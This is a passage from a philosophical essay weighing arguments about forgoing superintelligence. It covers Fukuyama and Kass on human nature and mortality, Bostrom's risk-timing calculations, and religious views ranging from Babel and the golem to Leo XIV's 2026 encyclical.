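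Carlsmith's picture of a good future as a garden is the most practical part of his essays for AI developers. A gardener plants and weeds but also lets things grow, and is glad when something she didn't plan comes up. Developers who followed her example would control their systems enough to keep people alive, but would not try to settle every value that later people and machines will live by. How much control is enough depends on engineering, and the essays offer little guidance on that, as Carlsmith warns.

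The redwood also helps with Kahane's question about the giver, because people can respect the tree even if nobody gave it. But Carlsmith recognizes that people can't decide what to respect by asking what is natural. Styrofoam and logging are part of nature in the broadest sense, and keeping the northern white rhino alive takes constant human control. He compares this part of green, which he trusts least, to G. A. Cohen's view that valuable things have a special claim because they already exist. He doesn't want to preserve cancer, though it is as much a given as the redwood. People seem to choose which given things to respect based on what they already value. If so, the fact that nobody made those things adds less reason to respect them than Sandel supposed.

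## Human nature, dignity and mortality in Kass and Fukuyama

Sandel and Carlsmith both had trouble saying which given things people should leave alone, but Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass are more specific. Fukuyama, a political scientist, wants to preserve the nature all humans share because he thinks equal rights depend on it. Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, defends a human lifespan that ends in old age. If longer lives and improved minds would not really benefit people, they would lose much less by forgoing superintelligence than its advocates suppose.

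### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, wanted to steer technology towards treating disease and away from redesigning human beings. His main reason was political, because he argued that rights come from human nature rather than from God or legislation. He used the name Factor X for what still entitles a person to respect once we ignore everything accidental about her, such as her skin colour, wealth and intelligence. Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, explains that Fukuyama's Factor X is reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness together in a whole human being, rather than any one of them alone. Every human has it and no other creature does, which in his view is why people may eat animals but not each other.

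Altering human nature could therefore endanger equality. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama recalls that women and black people did not count as fully human when Americans declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, and that including them took a long struggle. He fears that enhancement would reopen the question of who counts. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he tells Walker that he doesn't expect anyone to breed a race of slaves. He thinks elites are more likely to separate themselves genetically from everyone else, and that people will then demand different rights for different classes.

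Fukuyama (2002) also thought such harms would be easy to miss. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, he considered the self-copying machines that Joy feared to be among the easiest threats to deal with, because people protect themselves against obvious dangers. Medicine worried him more, because it might relieve a person's depression but also take away their creativity. By this reasoning, people should be especially watchful with a superintelligence that serves them well.

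Tobey, who also opposes genetic enhancement, finds the argument circular because Fukuyama introduces Factor X as whatever makes human beings special and then concludes that it is the human whole. Fukuyama also admits that people do not agree on which characteristics qualify someone for rights. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, adds that slavery and tyranny were common when nobody could alter anyone's biology, so a shared nature has never secured equality. Fukuyama could reply that a shared nature still gave reformers something to appeal to, since abolitionists could point out that an enslaved mother grieved for her children as any other mother would.

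The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended equal rights without appealing to a mysterious essence. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), he argued that the moral status of persons depends on reaching a threshold, so those who far exceed it have no higher status than those who just reach it. A brilliant physicist has no more rights than her bus driver. Buchanan worried that enhanced people might refuse to treat others as equals, but that would be a wrong they committed rather than a consequence of their better brains.

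Walker asked Fukuyama whether it would be less bad to upgrade everyone at once. Fukuyama replied that unanticipated consequences were one of the most powerful of several dangers, because evolution had tested human emotions over hundreds of thousands of years. If enhancement were available to everyone and guaranteed to have no unanticipated consequences, this precautionary argument would no longer apply, and neither would most of his argument about equality. He would still have his view that human nature is a source of values.

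### Good and bad in human nature

Buchanan disputed that view in "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009). He argued that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so knowing that a trait is natural doesn't tell us whether to keep it. People are naturally capable of sympathy but also readily turn against outsiders. Fukuyama knew this, and according to Tobey he answered that people are naturally violent but also naturally inclined to control violence, and can see which tendency should prevail by reasoning about their situation. But then the decision depends on their reasoning, which might equally favour altering people to make them less violent.

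A better defence is that the traits may be connected. Someone who removed aggression might also remove the courage to resist a bully. Fukuyama gave Walker the political example of rulers, who have always wanted compliant subjects. Labour camps and propaganda ultimately failed to produce them because human nature led people to resist, but genetic engineers might succeed. This is a good reason to deny governments that power, but it doesn't show that every natural trait is worth keeping. Buchanan accepted that some traits are linked, but he saw no reason to believe that all of them are linked so tightly that changing a bad one would always mean losing a good one.

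Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) distinguished dignity as a moral status that everyone has equally from dignity as a kind of nobility that people have in different degrees. He argued that posthumans, people whom technology had changed far beyond present human limits, could have both kinds without taking any away from anyone else. Like Kamm, he pointed out that nature's gifts include diseases, and he added the capacity for murder and genocide. In *Transhumanism*, his earlier reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom asked what specific argument would justify giving up the benefits of improving people's basic capacities.

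Bostrom's distinction shows that equal rights are compatible with very unequal abilities, but not that people would respect those rights. Humans have often treated weaker groups appallingly, so Fukuyama's fear is a reasonable prediction, even though his theory of rights doesn't establish it.

### Kass and Jonas on a finite life

In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), Kass asked whether much longer lives would be good for people who stayed healthy. He granted for the sake of argument that society could solve any problems of overcrowding and unequal access, so his objection does not depend on them. Unlike the papal teaching that human finitude is good, his argument does not appeal to a life after death.

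Kass thought mortality benefits each person in four ways. First, it keeps people interested in life; he doubted, for example, that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis. Second, it makes people serious, because a deadline forces them to decide what matters, whereas Homer's gods, who never die, live shallow lives. Third, beauty and love may depend on it, since people treasure flowers and each other partly because neither will last. Fourth, only someone who can die can risk her life for a cause. Kass admired Odysseus, who turned down a goddess's offer of immortality so that he could go home to his mortal wife.

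He also believed that people who want to live for ever really want something else, such as wisdom, complete love or the presence of God, which extra years would never supply. He thought they could take part in something lasting by raising children. In his view, most people eventually stop seeing the world as new, even if they stay healthy, because it has become familiar. The young bring back hope and boldness, but they can flourish only if their elders make way for them.

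Jonas had made a similar case in "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (1992). The burden is that a living thing can die at any moment, and the blessing is that everyone must die eventually, which makes room for newcomers who see the world for the first time. Jonas also thought that, because memory is limited, someone who lived for several centuries would either forget their early life, and with it part of who they were, or be so full of the past that they could no longer take in the present. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) remarks that Kass echoes Jonas in saying that limited time makes people creative and morally serious.

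Much of Kass's case concerns people who can never die, and superintelligence is unlikely to produce any. People who didn't age could still die in accidents. A firefighter with a thousand years ahead of her could still run into a burning house, and she would be risking more than any firefighter does now. The argument about boredom depends on people with more time carrying on with the same activities, but a bored tennis player could take up botany. Kass conceded that the desire to understand may not need a deadline and that the best friendships seem capable of growing indefinitely, though he considered these rare exceptions. But if understanding and friendship are among the best things in life, a longer life would offer more of both.

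The argument about renewal is stronger, because it can succeed even if each person would gain from living longer. Fukuyama told Walker that life extension is personally desirable but would be a social disaster. People form many of their attitudes when they are young, and societies often change only when one generation replaces another. He mentioned Castro and Franco, whose political careers went on longer than they should have. Term limits could remove old leaders from office, but old voters would still be able to vote.

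The loss of children would be harder to remedy. In a population of stable size, births equal deaths. If life expectancy rose from 73 years, roughly today's world average, to 1,400, such a population would have about one-nineteenth as many births as it does now, and most streets would have no children. Anyone who enjoys the company of children, or thinks that societies need people who are new to the world, has a reason to regret this. It is much less clear whether that loss outweighs everything people would gain from living longer, and Kass offered no way to compare the two.

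### Praising mortality while curing cancer

Kass said that there is no virtue in the death of a child or in any untimely death, so he had to explain which deaths are untimely. He challenged people who want to live longer to say how many more years would be reasonable, and found no principle for choosing between ten, fifteen and twenty. He faces the same difficulty in setting a natural span, which he put at about ninety years, though people once thought it was seventy. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a woman of 89 extends her life, and nobody would ask him to stop because she was nearly ninety.

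Kass could reply that he was praising mortality in general, not anyone's particular death. That is consistent, but if all that matters is that life is finite, a life of 500 years is fine, because it also ends. If the length matters too, he needs to give a reason for roughly the present length, and his four benefits don't provide one. Expecting to die at 150 might concentrate the mind as well as expecting to die at 90 does. Many people in their twenties already take life very seriously, even with decades ahead of them.

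It might be easier to distinguish between curing diseases and slowing ageing. Cures for cancer would let more people reach old age without greatly changing how long the oldest live. But ageing is a major cause of cancer, heart disease and dementia, so slowing it might be the best way to prevent all three. Kass would have to object to a drug that prevented them this way because it would also lengthen patients' lives.

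Kass objected even to a life of ordinary length in which people stayed fit until a sudden death. He thought gradual decline loosens people's attachment to life and makes death more acceptable, so without it every death would come as a shock. This may be true of some people, but it is a poor reason to leave someone's painful arthritis untreated. A study that Bostrom cites is also evidence against the general claim. It found that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. When researchers questioned the survivors again a year later, they were even less willing to give up time.

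### The deaths that delay would cost

If longer life is good, many people may die for every year that we go without superintelligence. More used this argument against Joy, and Bostrom (2026) quantifies it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which assumes that people who don't play are safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must either have a dangerous operation or eventually die of the disease.

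His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

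That figure does not mean people should accept a 97% risk, because they could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years, until the risk is roughly 19%. By then, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would roughly offset the benefit. If the risk started at 10%, the best choice under the formula would be to launch at once.

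Bostrom also gives additional years less value as lives grow longer, because most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. He also considers giving less weight to the distant future. Both changes can lengthen the recommended wait, but usually not by much. In the simple timing model, never building superintelligence is the best choice only if the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, although he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

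These delays are far shorter than the millions of years that *Astronomical Waste* would accept, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes a person-affecting view and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. In a note introducing the 2026 paper online, Bostrom stressed that a complete judgement would have to consider other factors.

Even some existing people reject the gamble for themselves. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

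The comparison with surgery has the same weakness as More's argument, which equates individual deaths with extinction, because a patient who dies leaves other people alive. Kass cared about the succession of generations more than about any one person's survival. Extinction would end that succession, so his view makes success less valuable and failure much worse than they are in Bostrom's calculation.

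The calculation also depends on how much longer and better people's lives would be. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average lifespan, building it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of extinction were below 33%.

| Effect of success on people now alive | Highest risk at which building immediately beats never building |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years left instead of 40, same quality | 97% |
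| 60 years left instead of 40, same quality | 33% |
| 40 years left, life twice as good | 50% |
| 40 years left, life a tenth better | 9% |

The last two rows apply if, as Kass argues, extra years are worthless. His argument could greatly reduce the risk worth taking, but it would not by itself rule out building superintelligence. If superintelligence made an ordinary lifespan twice as good, for instance by ending pain and poverty, Bostrom's method would still favour building it at a risk of up to 50%.

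Bostrom discusses a view close to Kass's, on which a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. He accepts that this would justify considerably longer delays, especially for the sake of young people who have not yet had their seventy years. But he thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to accompany it. A woman of 90 with a healthy body, living friends and new things to learn might value the next year as much as she did at 30. This argument is persuasive for the next year, and perhaps for the next fifty, but nobody has lived for 400 years, so Jonas's worry about memory remains open.

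Bostrom's case for haste also depends on these lives not being saved some other way. He notes that a breakthrough against ageing could come from less advanced AI or from ordinary research. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people were confident that such a breakthrough would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. The argument that people will die during a delay is therefore weaker against a society that gives up superintelligence but invests heavily in medicine and narrower AI.

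### Superintelligence without enhancement

Kass and Fukuyama object mainly to altering people, and a superintelligence need not alter anyone. A government could let it design vaccines and power stations but ban genetic enhancement and drugs that slow ageing, so that people kept the same bodies and lifespans as before. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that people would remain special even if machines did almost everything better, because only a creature with a nervous system can feel pain and love and so fully understand the consequences of its actions. He asserts, but doesn't prove, that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a system. If he is right, building superintelligence would leave human distinctiveness intact.

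Such a ban might be hard to keep in place. The 2009 First Things essay expresses doubt that people could choose to die once death was no longer a natural necessity. Once a treatment existed, refusing it would amount to choosing death, and few patients would do so. Kass likewise expected democratic majorities to want ever longer lives. Someone who shares this fear might conclude that people can preserve mortality only by never building the machine that could end it. But the same reasoning would count against all research on ageing, including the experiments Kass described in which a mutation in a single gene lengthened the lives of fruit flies by half. If that research continued, forgoing superintelligence might only postpone the treatments he feared.

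Fukuyama has a separate objection that applies even if nobody's body changes. He told Walker that the big issue with AI will be power, and whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions about human beings. He suspects they will. He also thinks people get their dignity from useful work and so would not accept a guaranteed income in place of a job, though he doubts that machines will make human labour redundant. These concerns are closer to Jonas's defence of self-government and serious work than to Factor X, and a ban on enhancement would not address them.

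The arguments from nature and mortality also do not count against most of the other promised benefits, though knowledge is a partial exception. In *Beyond Therapy*, a discussion paper for the President's Council, Kass (2003) objected to drugs and implants that improve people without any effort or understanding on their part. A mathematician who receives a proof from a machine hasn't earned it by her own work, but she can still study it until she understands it, as students do with other people's proofs. Kass also accepted that more time to learn might simply be good.

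Kass had no objection to ordinary medicine, and his hopes for future generations depend on protecting them from plagues and wars. Fukuyama, in *We will undermine the principle of equality*, wanted science to serve human ends, which surely include feeding the hungry. Both can want these things without thinking that superintelligence is the only way to achieve them or that it is safe enough to try. But many children who die of malaria are under five, and someone could accept everything Kass wrote about old age and still see forgoing superintelligence as a great loss if it would have saved such children sooner.

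## Religious arguments about pride, idols and human limits

Kass defended mortality without appealing to God, but many people object to superintelligence on openly religious grounds, often saying that its builders are playing God. The phrase can mean that the builders claim knowledge people don't have, that they take a role reserved to God, that they or their customers worship something people made, or that they despise the limits of being a creature. Someone can be guilty of only one of these. For example, a careful engineer who worships nothing may still despise the human body.

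### Playing God without God

The charge that people are too sure of their own knowledge does not depend on religion. In "Playing God" (2009), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that unbelievers can also use the phrase, for people who act with unjustified confidence in their own knowledge, power or goodness. A planner who demolishes a neighbourhood because he is sure he knows how its residents ought to live plays God in this sense. An American presidential commission took a similar view in *Splicing Life* (1982), its report on genetic engineering. After consulting theologians, it concluded that the new techniques raised questions of responsibility but did not usurp powers that people should never have. Better evidence can answer a charge of overconfidence, so this charge alone supports only a pause in building superintelligence.

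The charge of taking God's role assumes that God exists and that we can know which decisions he has kept for himself. David Hume challenged the second assumption in "Of Suicide". He argued that if only God may decide when people die, then a man who pushes away a stone falling on his head also interferes, because he prolongs a life that the laws of nature were about to end. Believers can reply that they know from scripture and tradition what God forbids, but no scripture mentions superintelligence, so they have to argue by analogy. Unbelievers can still argue that nobody has the authority to impose a permanent ruler on humanity.

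The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the fear of playing God differently in "Playing God: Genes, Clones, and Luck" (2000). He argued that ordinary morality depends on a boundary between what people choose and what they must accept as luck. When a technology moves that boundary, people lose their bearings and feel that something is wrong before they can say what. This explains well why genetic tests disturb parents who would once have had no decision to make. Dworkin concluded that people should accept the new responsibility because refusing it would be cowardly. If that conclusion is used to defend building superintelligence, it has the same weakness as More's praise of the drive to overcome limits, because other people would share the risk.

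The secular counterpart of idolatry is trusting or obeying something more than it deserves. A machine guaranteed to be reliable would deserve a good deal of trust, so the objection to trusting it would mostly disappear. The objection to obeying it would remain for anyone who, like Jonas, thinks people should make certain decisions themselves. The charge of despising limits depends on what makes those limits valuable. Sandel tried to explain their value by calling life a gift, even if no one gave it, whereas religious writers can say who gave it and why.

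### Babel and the golem

In the Book of Genesis, people who share one language start building a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". They want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God observes that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, confuses their language and scatters them.

The Babel story never states exactly what the builders did wrong. In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV blames pride, self-sufficiency and a uniformity that left no room for difference. In an old rabbinic retelling, the builders ignore a man who falls from the tower but weep when a brick falls. Neither interpretation condemns skill or ambition as such. Leo compares Babel with the Book of Nehemiah, in which Jews returning from exile rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. Nehemiah prays, inspects the ruins and gives each family a section to repair. The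 two projects differ in whom they serve and who takes part, so Leo's comparison counts against a few companies racing for dominance more than against any particular machine. The comparison is limited because a superintelligence, unlike a wall, might not do what its builders expected, however well they had cooperated.

The golem, an artificial man in Jewish tradition, is a closer parallel. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Nobody in the passage blames Rava, who held that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rabbi Zevi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, later concluded that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer, citing Rabbi Zeira's treatment of Rava's man.

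The best-known golem stories describe two different dangers. In a popular legend from Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew forgets to deactivate his golem before the Sabbath and it runs wild, which more care would have prevented. In a medieval story that the historian Gershom Scholem retold, the prophet Jeremiah and a companion make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scratches out one letter, which changes "truth" to "dead". He explains that people will now say there is no God except the two who made him, and on his advice they unmake him. This golem is wise, honest and completely safe. The danger is that people will admire his makers too much, and guaranteeing his good behaviour would not remove that danger.

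Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) used both kinds of warning. Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the book, he called the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. A computer program had already learned to beat its author at draughts, and Wiener compared this to the contest between God and Satan in the Book of Job, where a creator plays a real game against his creature.

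Wiener's warning about control came from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and are then offered that sum as compensation after machinery kills their son at the factory where he works. Wiener thought a learning machine might likewise do exactly what people asked for and not what they would have wanted. The guaranteed case assumes that this would not happen.

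Wiener also criticised people he called gadget worshippers, who admired machines for their speed and accuracy. He suspected some of them of a worse motive, which was to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions by handing them to a device. A general who lets a computer choose the targets, for example, can tell himself that he killed nobody. This is a secular form of idolatry, and it would be wrong even if the computer chose well. Wiener didn't object to building machines, but he wanted people to give them the tasks that suit machines and keep the human ones. He expected that people would have to think more in the future.

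### Leo XIV's encyclical

Leo XIV dated the encyclical 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Encyclicals are among the Catholic Church's most authoritative teaching documents, according to the Australian Catholic University's article *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (2026). Leo's main discussion of AI and human limits is in paragraphs 97 to 130. He begins by demanding that human intelligence, with its conscience and freedom, always guide innovation and decide its limits.

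Leo then denies that AI is morally neutral, because every tool embodies choices about what to measure, what to ignore and what to optimise. For example, a bank's program that scores applicants by missed payments, but ignores why they missed them, reflects a view of what matters about a person. Someone must therefore examine a system's design as well as whether people use it well. Leo applies this to efforts to align AI with human values. He thinks a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral, which is close to Lewis's complaint about the Conditioners.

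Leo also wants to "disarm" AI. He means freeing it from a race that he considers economic and intellectual as well as military, and rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He adds that this "does not mean rejecting technology". He asks developers to take particular care because innovation can be a way of participating in God's act of creation. He suggests that people who design AI systems, like novelists, have to consider the values their work conveys.

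He writes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". In his account, people discover compassion, generosity and the closeness of God when they fall ill, lose someone or fail. He accepts that relieving suffering is right, but he thinks that eliminating it completely would also extinguish love and desire, since anyone who loves can be hurt.

Part of this is plausible without religion. A woman who has nursed her dying father may well understand other people's grief better. But nobody should withhold a cure from him so that she can learn this, and Leo doesn't suggest it. Like much of Kass's case, Leo's argument applies to a life without limits, which superintelligence is unlikely to bring. Even without cancer, people could still love someone who didn't love them back, or betray a friend.

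The sentence most relevant to superintelligence is in paragraph 126, where Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". The most natural interpretation is that nobody may treat humanity as obsolete, rather than that no machine may be cleverer than people. Leo has already said that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and he counts this as a benefit in many fields. The paragraph ends a discussion of transhumanism and of posthumanism, whose more radical advocates look forward to a new evolutionary stage beyond humanity. Leo objects that if people regard human beings as something to be surpassed, they will find it easier to treat some lives as less worthy and to sacrifice the weakest. He then welcomes technology that relieves suffering, provided that people keep their capacity for relationship and love.

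The encyclical rules out building superintelligence as humanity's successor, even if the succession were painless. It also counts against letting a machine govern people because it is more capable than they are. Both are claims about duty that would hold even if a good outcome were guaranteed. But Leo's words don't rule out a superintelligence that designs vaccines while people remain responsible for every decision. For that case he offers John Paul II's test of whether a technology makes human life "more human" in every respect. Amish communities similarly judge telephones and tractors by their effect on communal life. The test could lead to a refusal, but Leo doesn't say that it must.

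Leo never discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes this omission and his silence on the catastrophic risks that leading scientists fear. The omission does weaken the encyclical as advice to governments, although Leo explains that statements about AI quickly go out of date. It also means that neither side of the debate over a ban can quote him in support without extending what he wrote. Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI whom Transformer quotes, had been more specific. He said that the development of superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight", which sets a condition for building it rather than prohibiting it.

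### Two other Vatican documents

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Church departments that Pope Francis approved, had already mentioned superintelligence by name. It said that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it treated misuse by malicious people as the more immediate worry. It also called for a clear stand against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity. Someone who believed that superintelligence was inherently deadly could derive a ban from this principle, but would need other grounds for that belief.

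The note's main religious warning is about idolatry. The Psalms mock idols that have mouths but cannot speak. According to the note, AI may be more seductive than a golden calf because it can speak, or seem to. The note adds that people who turned to AI as a being greater than themselves would really be worshipping humanity, since people made the machine and trained it on their own words. Jeremiah's golem gave much the same warning. The warning doesn't imply that nobody may build the machine, because people could also avoid idolatry by not worshipping it.

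A footnote adds that a future AGI, however intelligent it appeared, would still be only "functional", performing the tasks of a mind without being a person. If so, a world of machines without humans would contain nobody. That would give Catholics a firmer answer than Jonas had to the idea that machines could replace humans without loss. But the doctrine does not make superintelligence less powerful, because a system that only functioned like a brilliant strategist could still win a war.

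The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican on doctrine, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March 2026. The document describes the wish to go beyond oneself as part of human nature. It distinguishes a good form of this wish, in which people open themselves to something greater than their nature, from a bad form, in which they replace or suppress what is human. Its example of the good form is Dante, who coined the word *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happens to him as he rises through Paradise by God's power.

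The theologians are more hostile to AGI than Leo is to AI. They think some people are pursuing it without the caution that comes from recognising proper limits. They describe knowledge with no body, relationships or moral sense as a threat to humanity's true good, and they fear a vicious circle in which people ask AI to manage the problems AI has caused. When they criticise transhumanism, they quote Jonas's imperative about the permanence of genuine human life as a principle inherited from humanism. But they do not propose a ban, and elsewhere they praise the health benefits of new technology.

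They also ask whether "resentment" of real life is a good starting point for progress. This is a useful question for someone who wants to abolish the human body, but a doctor who hates malaria doesn't resent human nature. The commission recognises the difference between fighting unjust conditions and rejecting oneself.

### Cleverness as a caricature of God

*“Superintelligence” as Caricature*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November 2026 meeting, disputes that greater intelligence would be an improvement at all. It draws on the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, who argued in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that God is the standard of goodness and that other things are excellent by resembling him.

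The argument starts from Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Aristotle called this *deinotēs*, or cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, good or bad. The next premise is that cleverness is an "impure excellence", bound up with a deficiency, so it can't properly be attributed to God, perhaps because only a being that can't get what it wants directly needs to plan. The conclusion is that people who enhance their cleverness with drugs or computers exaggerate some of God's features at the expense of others and become caricatures of him.

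The charge of caricature depends on imbalance. Courage also seems to involve a deficiency, since only someone who can be hurt needs it, yet more courage doesn't automatically make a person grotesque. Greater cleverness would distort people if their kindness and judgement did not grow too, so the argument needs a reason to expect that imbalance. The argument is also about people, whom Christians believe God made in his image. A separate machine could become arbitrarily clever without changing anyone's likeness to God, unless people began to imitate it or to value themselves only for the abilities they shared with it.

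Even so, the argument is a good reply to anyone who treats superintelligence as a higher form of life simply because it is more intelligent. It is much less relevant to someone who wants superintelligence to find cures, since a tool can be useful in medicine without being an image of God.

In *What Is Super About Super Intelligence?*, a 2024 essay in a Catholic journal, Trudeau doubts that people want superintelligence. He argues that people who dream of improvement hope to become more fully themselves, so they would hardly want a separate mind of a completely different kind. He imagines explorers who reach a huge structure around a distant star and gradually work out how it was made. He says its builders had only human intelligence and a head start, because we might not even recognize a truly superhuman mind's work as engineering.

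By that standard, a machine could outperform every scientist and still not count as superhuman, so Trudeau's conclusion doesn't apply to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. His conclusion also assumes that people would want such a mind for its own sake. The parents of a sick child want the child to recover and needn't care what kind of mind finds the treatment. Trudeau himself welcomes AI that predicts protein structures and wants more funding for tools for specific problems.

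### Other faiths and the defenders of building

Several traditions treat building as a religious task. Rabbis have long taught that God left creation unfinished. In one ancient story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or man's are finer. Akiva shows him ears of wheat and loaves of bread, and the governor has to admit that the loaves are better. In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965), the American rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik found two Adams in Genesis. The first obeys a divine command to master the world, and Soloveitchik counted scientists and engineers among this Adam's heirs. The second is lonely and humble, and seeks God. Soloveitchik held that a person needs to be both. On this view, pride means neglecting the second Adam, and mastery itself is not a sin.

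Philip Hefner, a Lutheran theologian, called human beings "created co-creators" in *The Human Factor* (1993). In his view, they are creatures who depend on God, but God has given them the freedom to help bring about the future. Ted Peters, another Lutheran, argued in *Playing God?* (1997) that the phrase "playing God" gives no good theological reason to stop genetic research. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association go further and believe that Christ calls them to use technology, among other means, to work against illness, hunger and death.

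These writers have a strong answer to the claim that only God should create. But a co-creator can still make something he shouldn't. Leo accepts that people share in creation and concludes that developers have a greater responsibility as a result. Co-creation also doesn't clearly support making a superintelligence that would take over the work of creating. If people honour God by sharing in creation, they might honour him less by handing their share to a machine.

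In 2019, the Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published a statement by evangelical Protestants on the future of AI. The signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities and did not object to this. They denied that it could ever have the worth of a human being, and said no one should use it to subvert the stewardship of the earth that God gave to humanity. So they, too, would accept very capable AI that serves people but not AI that rules them.

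Orthodox Christians speak of *theosis*, in which people come to share God's life by his grace. Like Leo, they can therefore contrast grace with technical self-improvement. The Russian Orthodox bishops' *Bases of the Social Concept* (2000) warned, in a discussion of biotechnology, that people who put themselves in God's place by altering his creation at will may bring new suffering on humanity. The warning combines an objection to taking God's role with a prediction of harm, and it is unclear which would be enough on its own.

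In the Qur'an, God makes human beings his deputies on earth, and Satan boasts that he will make them alter God's creation. Muslims can find in this both a mandate for technology and a warning about it. The Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr connects the two by insisting that people are God's servants as well as his deputies. He considers no creature more dangerous than a deputy who has forgotten he is a servant. Nasr is criticising the spirit in which someone builds, so a Muslim engineer could answer him by building humbly, within limits she believes God has set.

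Most Buddhists recognise no creator whose role the builders of a superintelligence could usurp, but they can object that suffering comes from craving, which a machine that satisfied every wish might increase. But compassion for all beings that can suffer is also a central Buddhist ideal, and some scholars want to build it into AI. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that a machine should aim at a kind of enlightenment that combines technical and ethical excellence. A Buddhist who agreed with him might welcome a superintelligence that met this standard.

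### Grace and the value claim

Leo XIV ends his discussion of limits by saying that what is truly "more than human" comes from God's grace, through Christ, and that no technique can produce it. Following Thomas Aquinas, he says that the distance between human nature and God's life is infinite and that only God can cross it. The commission's theologians make an even broader claim, that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ's newness has not already included. Saveriani's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a notice from the Xaverian missionaries, quotes this line in Italian.

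If this is true, the greatest good humans can attain doesn't depend on superintelligence. A peasant in the year 900 could attain it, and so could anyone in a future without superintelligence. This gives believers a strong reply to Bostrom's charge that forgoing superintelligence would curtail humanity's potential.

The value claim also requires that superintelligence would add nothing else that matters. One argument for this treats union with God as infinitely good, so that adding a finite good, such as a cure for cancer, leaves the total unchanged. But the same reasoning implies that penicillin and the Good Samaritan's help added nothing of value, which Leo plainly doesn't believe. A better method is to compare futures first by whether people can reach God and then, if they can in both, by health, knowledge and everything else. By this method, a safe superintelligence that cured diseases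 would make the future better, so the value claim would be false even for believers.

Belief in eternal life could even strengthen Bostrom's case. If each new person can enjoy God for ever, settling other stars might matter far more than he supposed. The commission offers a partial answer by insisting that only God can decide who is born and who dies. Christians who accept this principle needn't think they have failed anyone by leaving a galaxy empty. The principle also gives them no reason to let living people die of curable diseases.

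A believer could still argue that superintelligence would make people less open to grace. In Deuteronomy, Moses warns the Israelites that once they have eaten well and built fine houses, they may grow proud and forget God. People with a machine that answered every question and met every need might forget him more thoroughly. If so, a poorer future could be better for them overall. Guaranteeing their health and physical safety would not remove this danger, because the danger is to their souls.

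But the prediction is uncertain, because people pray in rich countries and lose their faith in poor ones. It also doesn't depend on superintelligence, since ordinary prosperity could have the same effect. And it gives an unbeliever no reason to accept a ban. She may agree with Leo that nursing her father taught her compassion, but if there is no grace, she has to weigh that lesson against the treatment that might have saved him.

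## Moral repugnance as evidence

Someone with no religion and no theory of human nature may still recoil from the idea of a superhuman machine. Kass thought such a reaction can be evidence that something is wrong. He first made the argument in 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe.

*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), an expanded version of Kass's original article, starts from the premises that some revulsion expresses moral knowledge people can't fully put into words and that revulsion at human cloning is of this kind. It concludes that this revulsion counts against cloning even if nobody can say exactly what is wrong with cloning.

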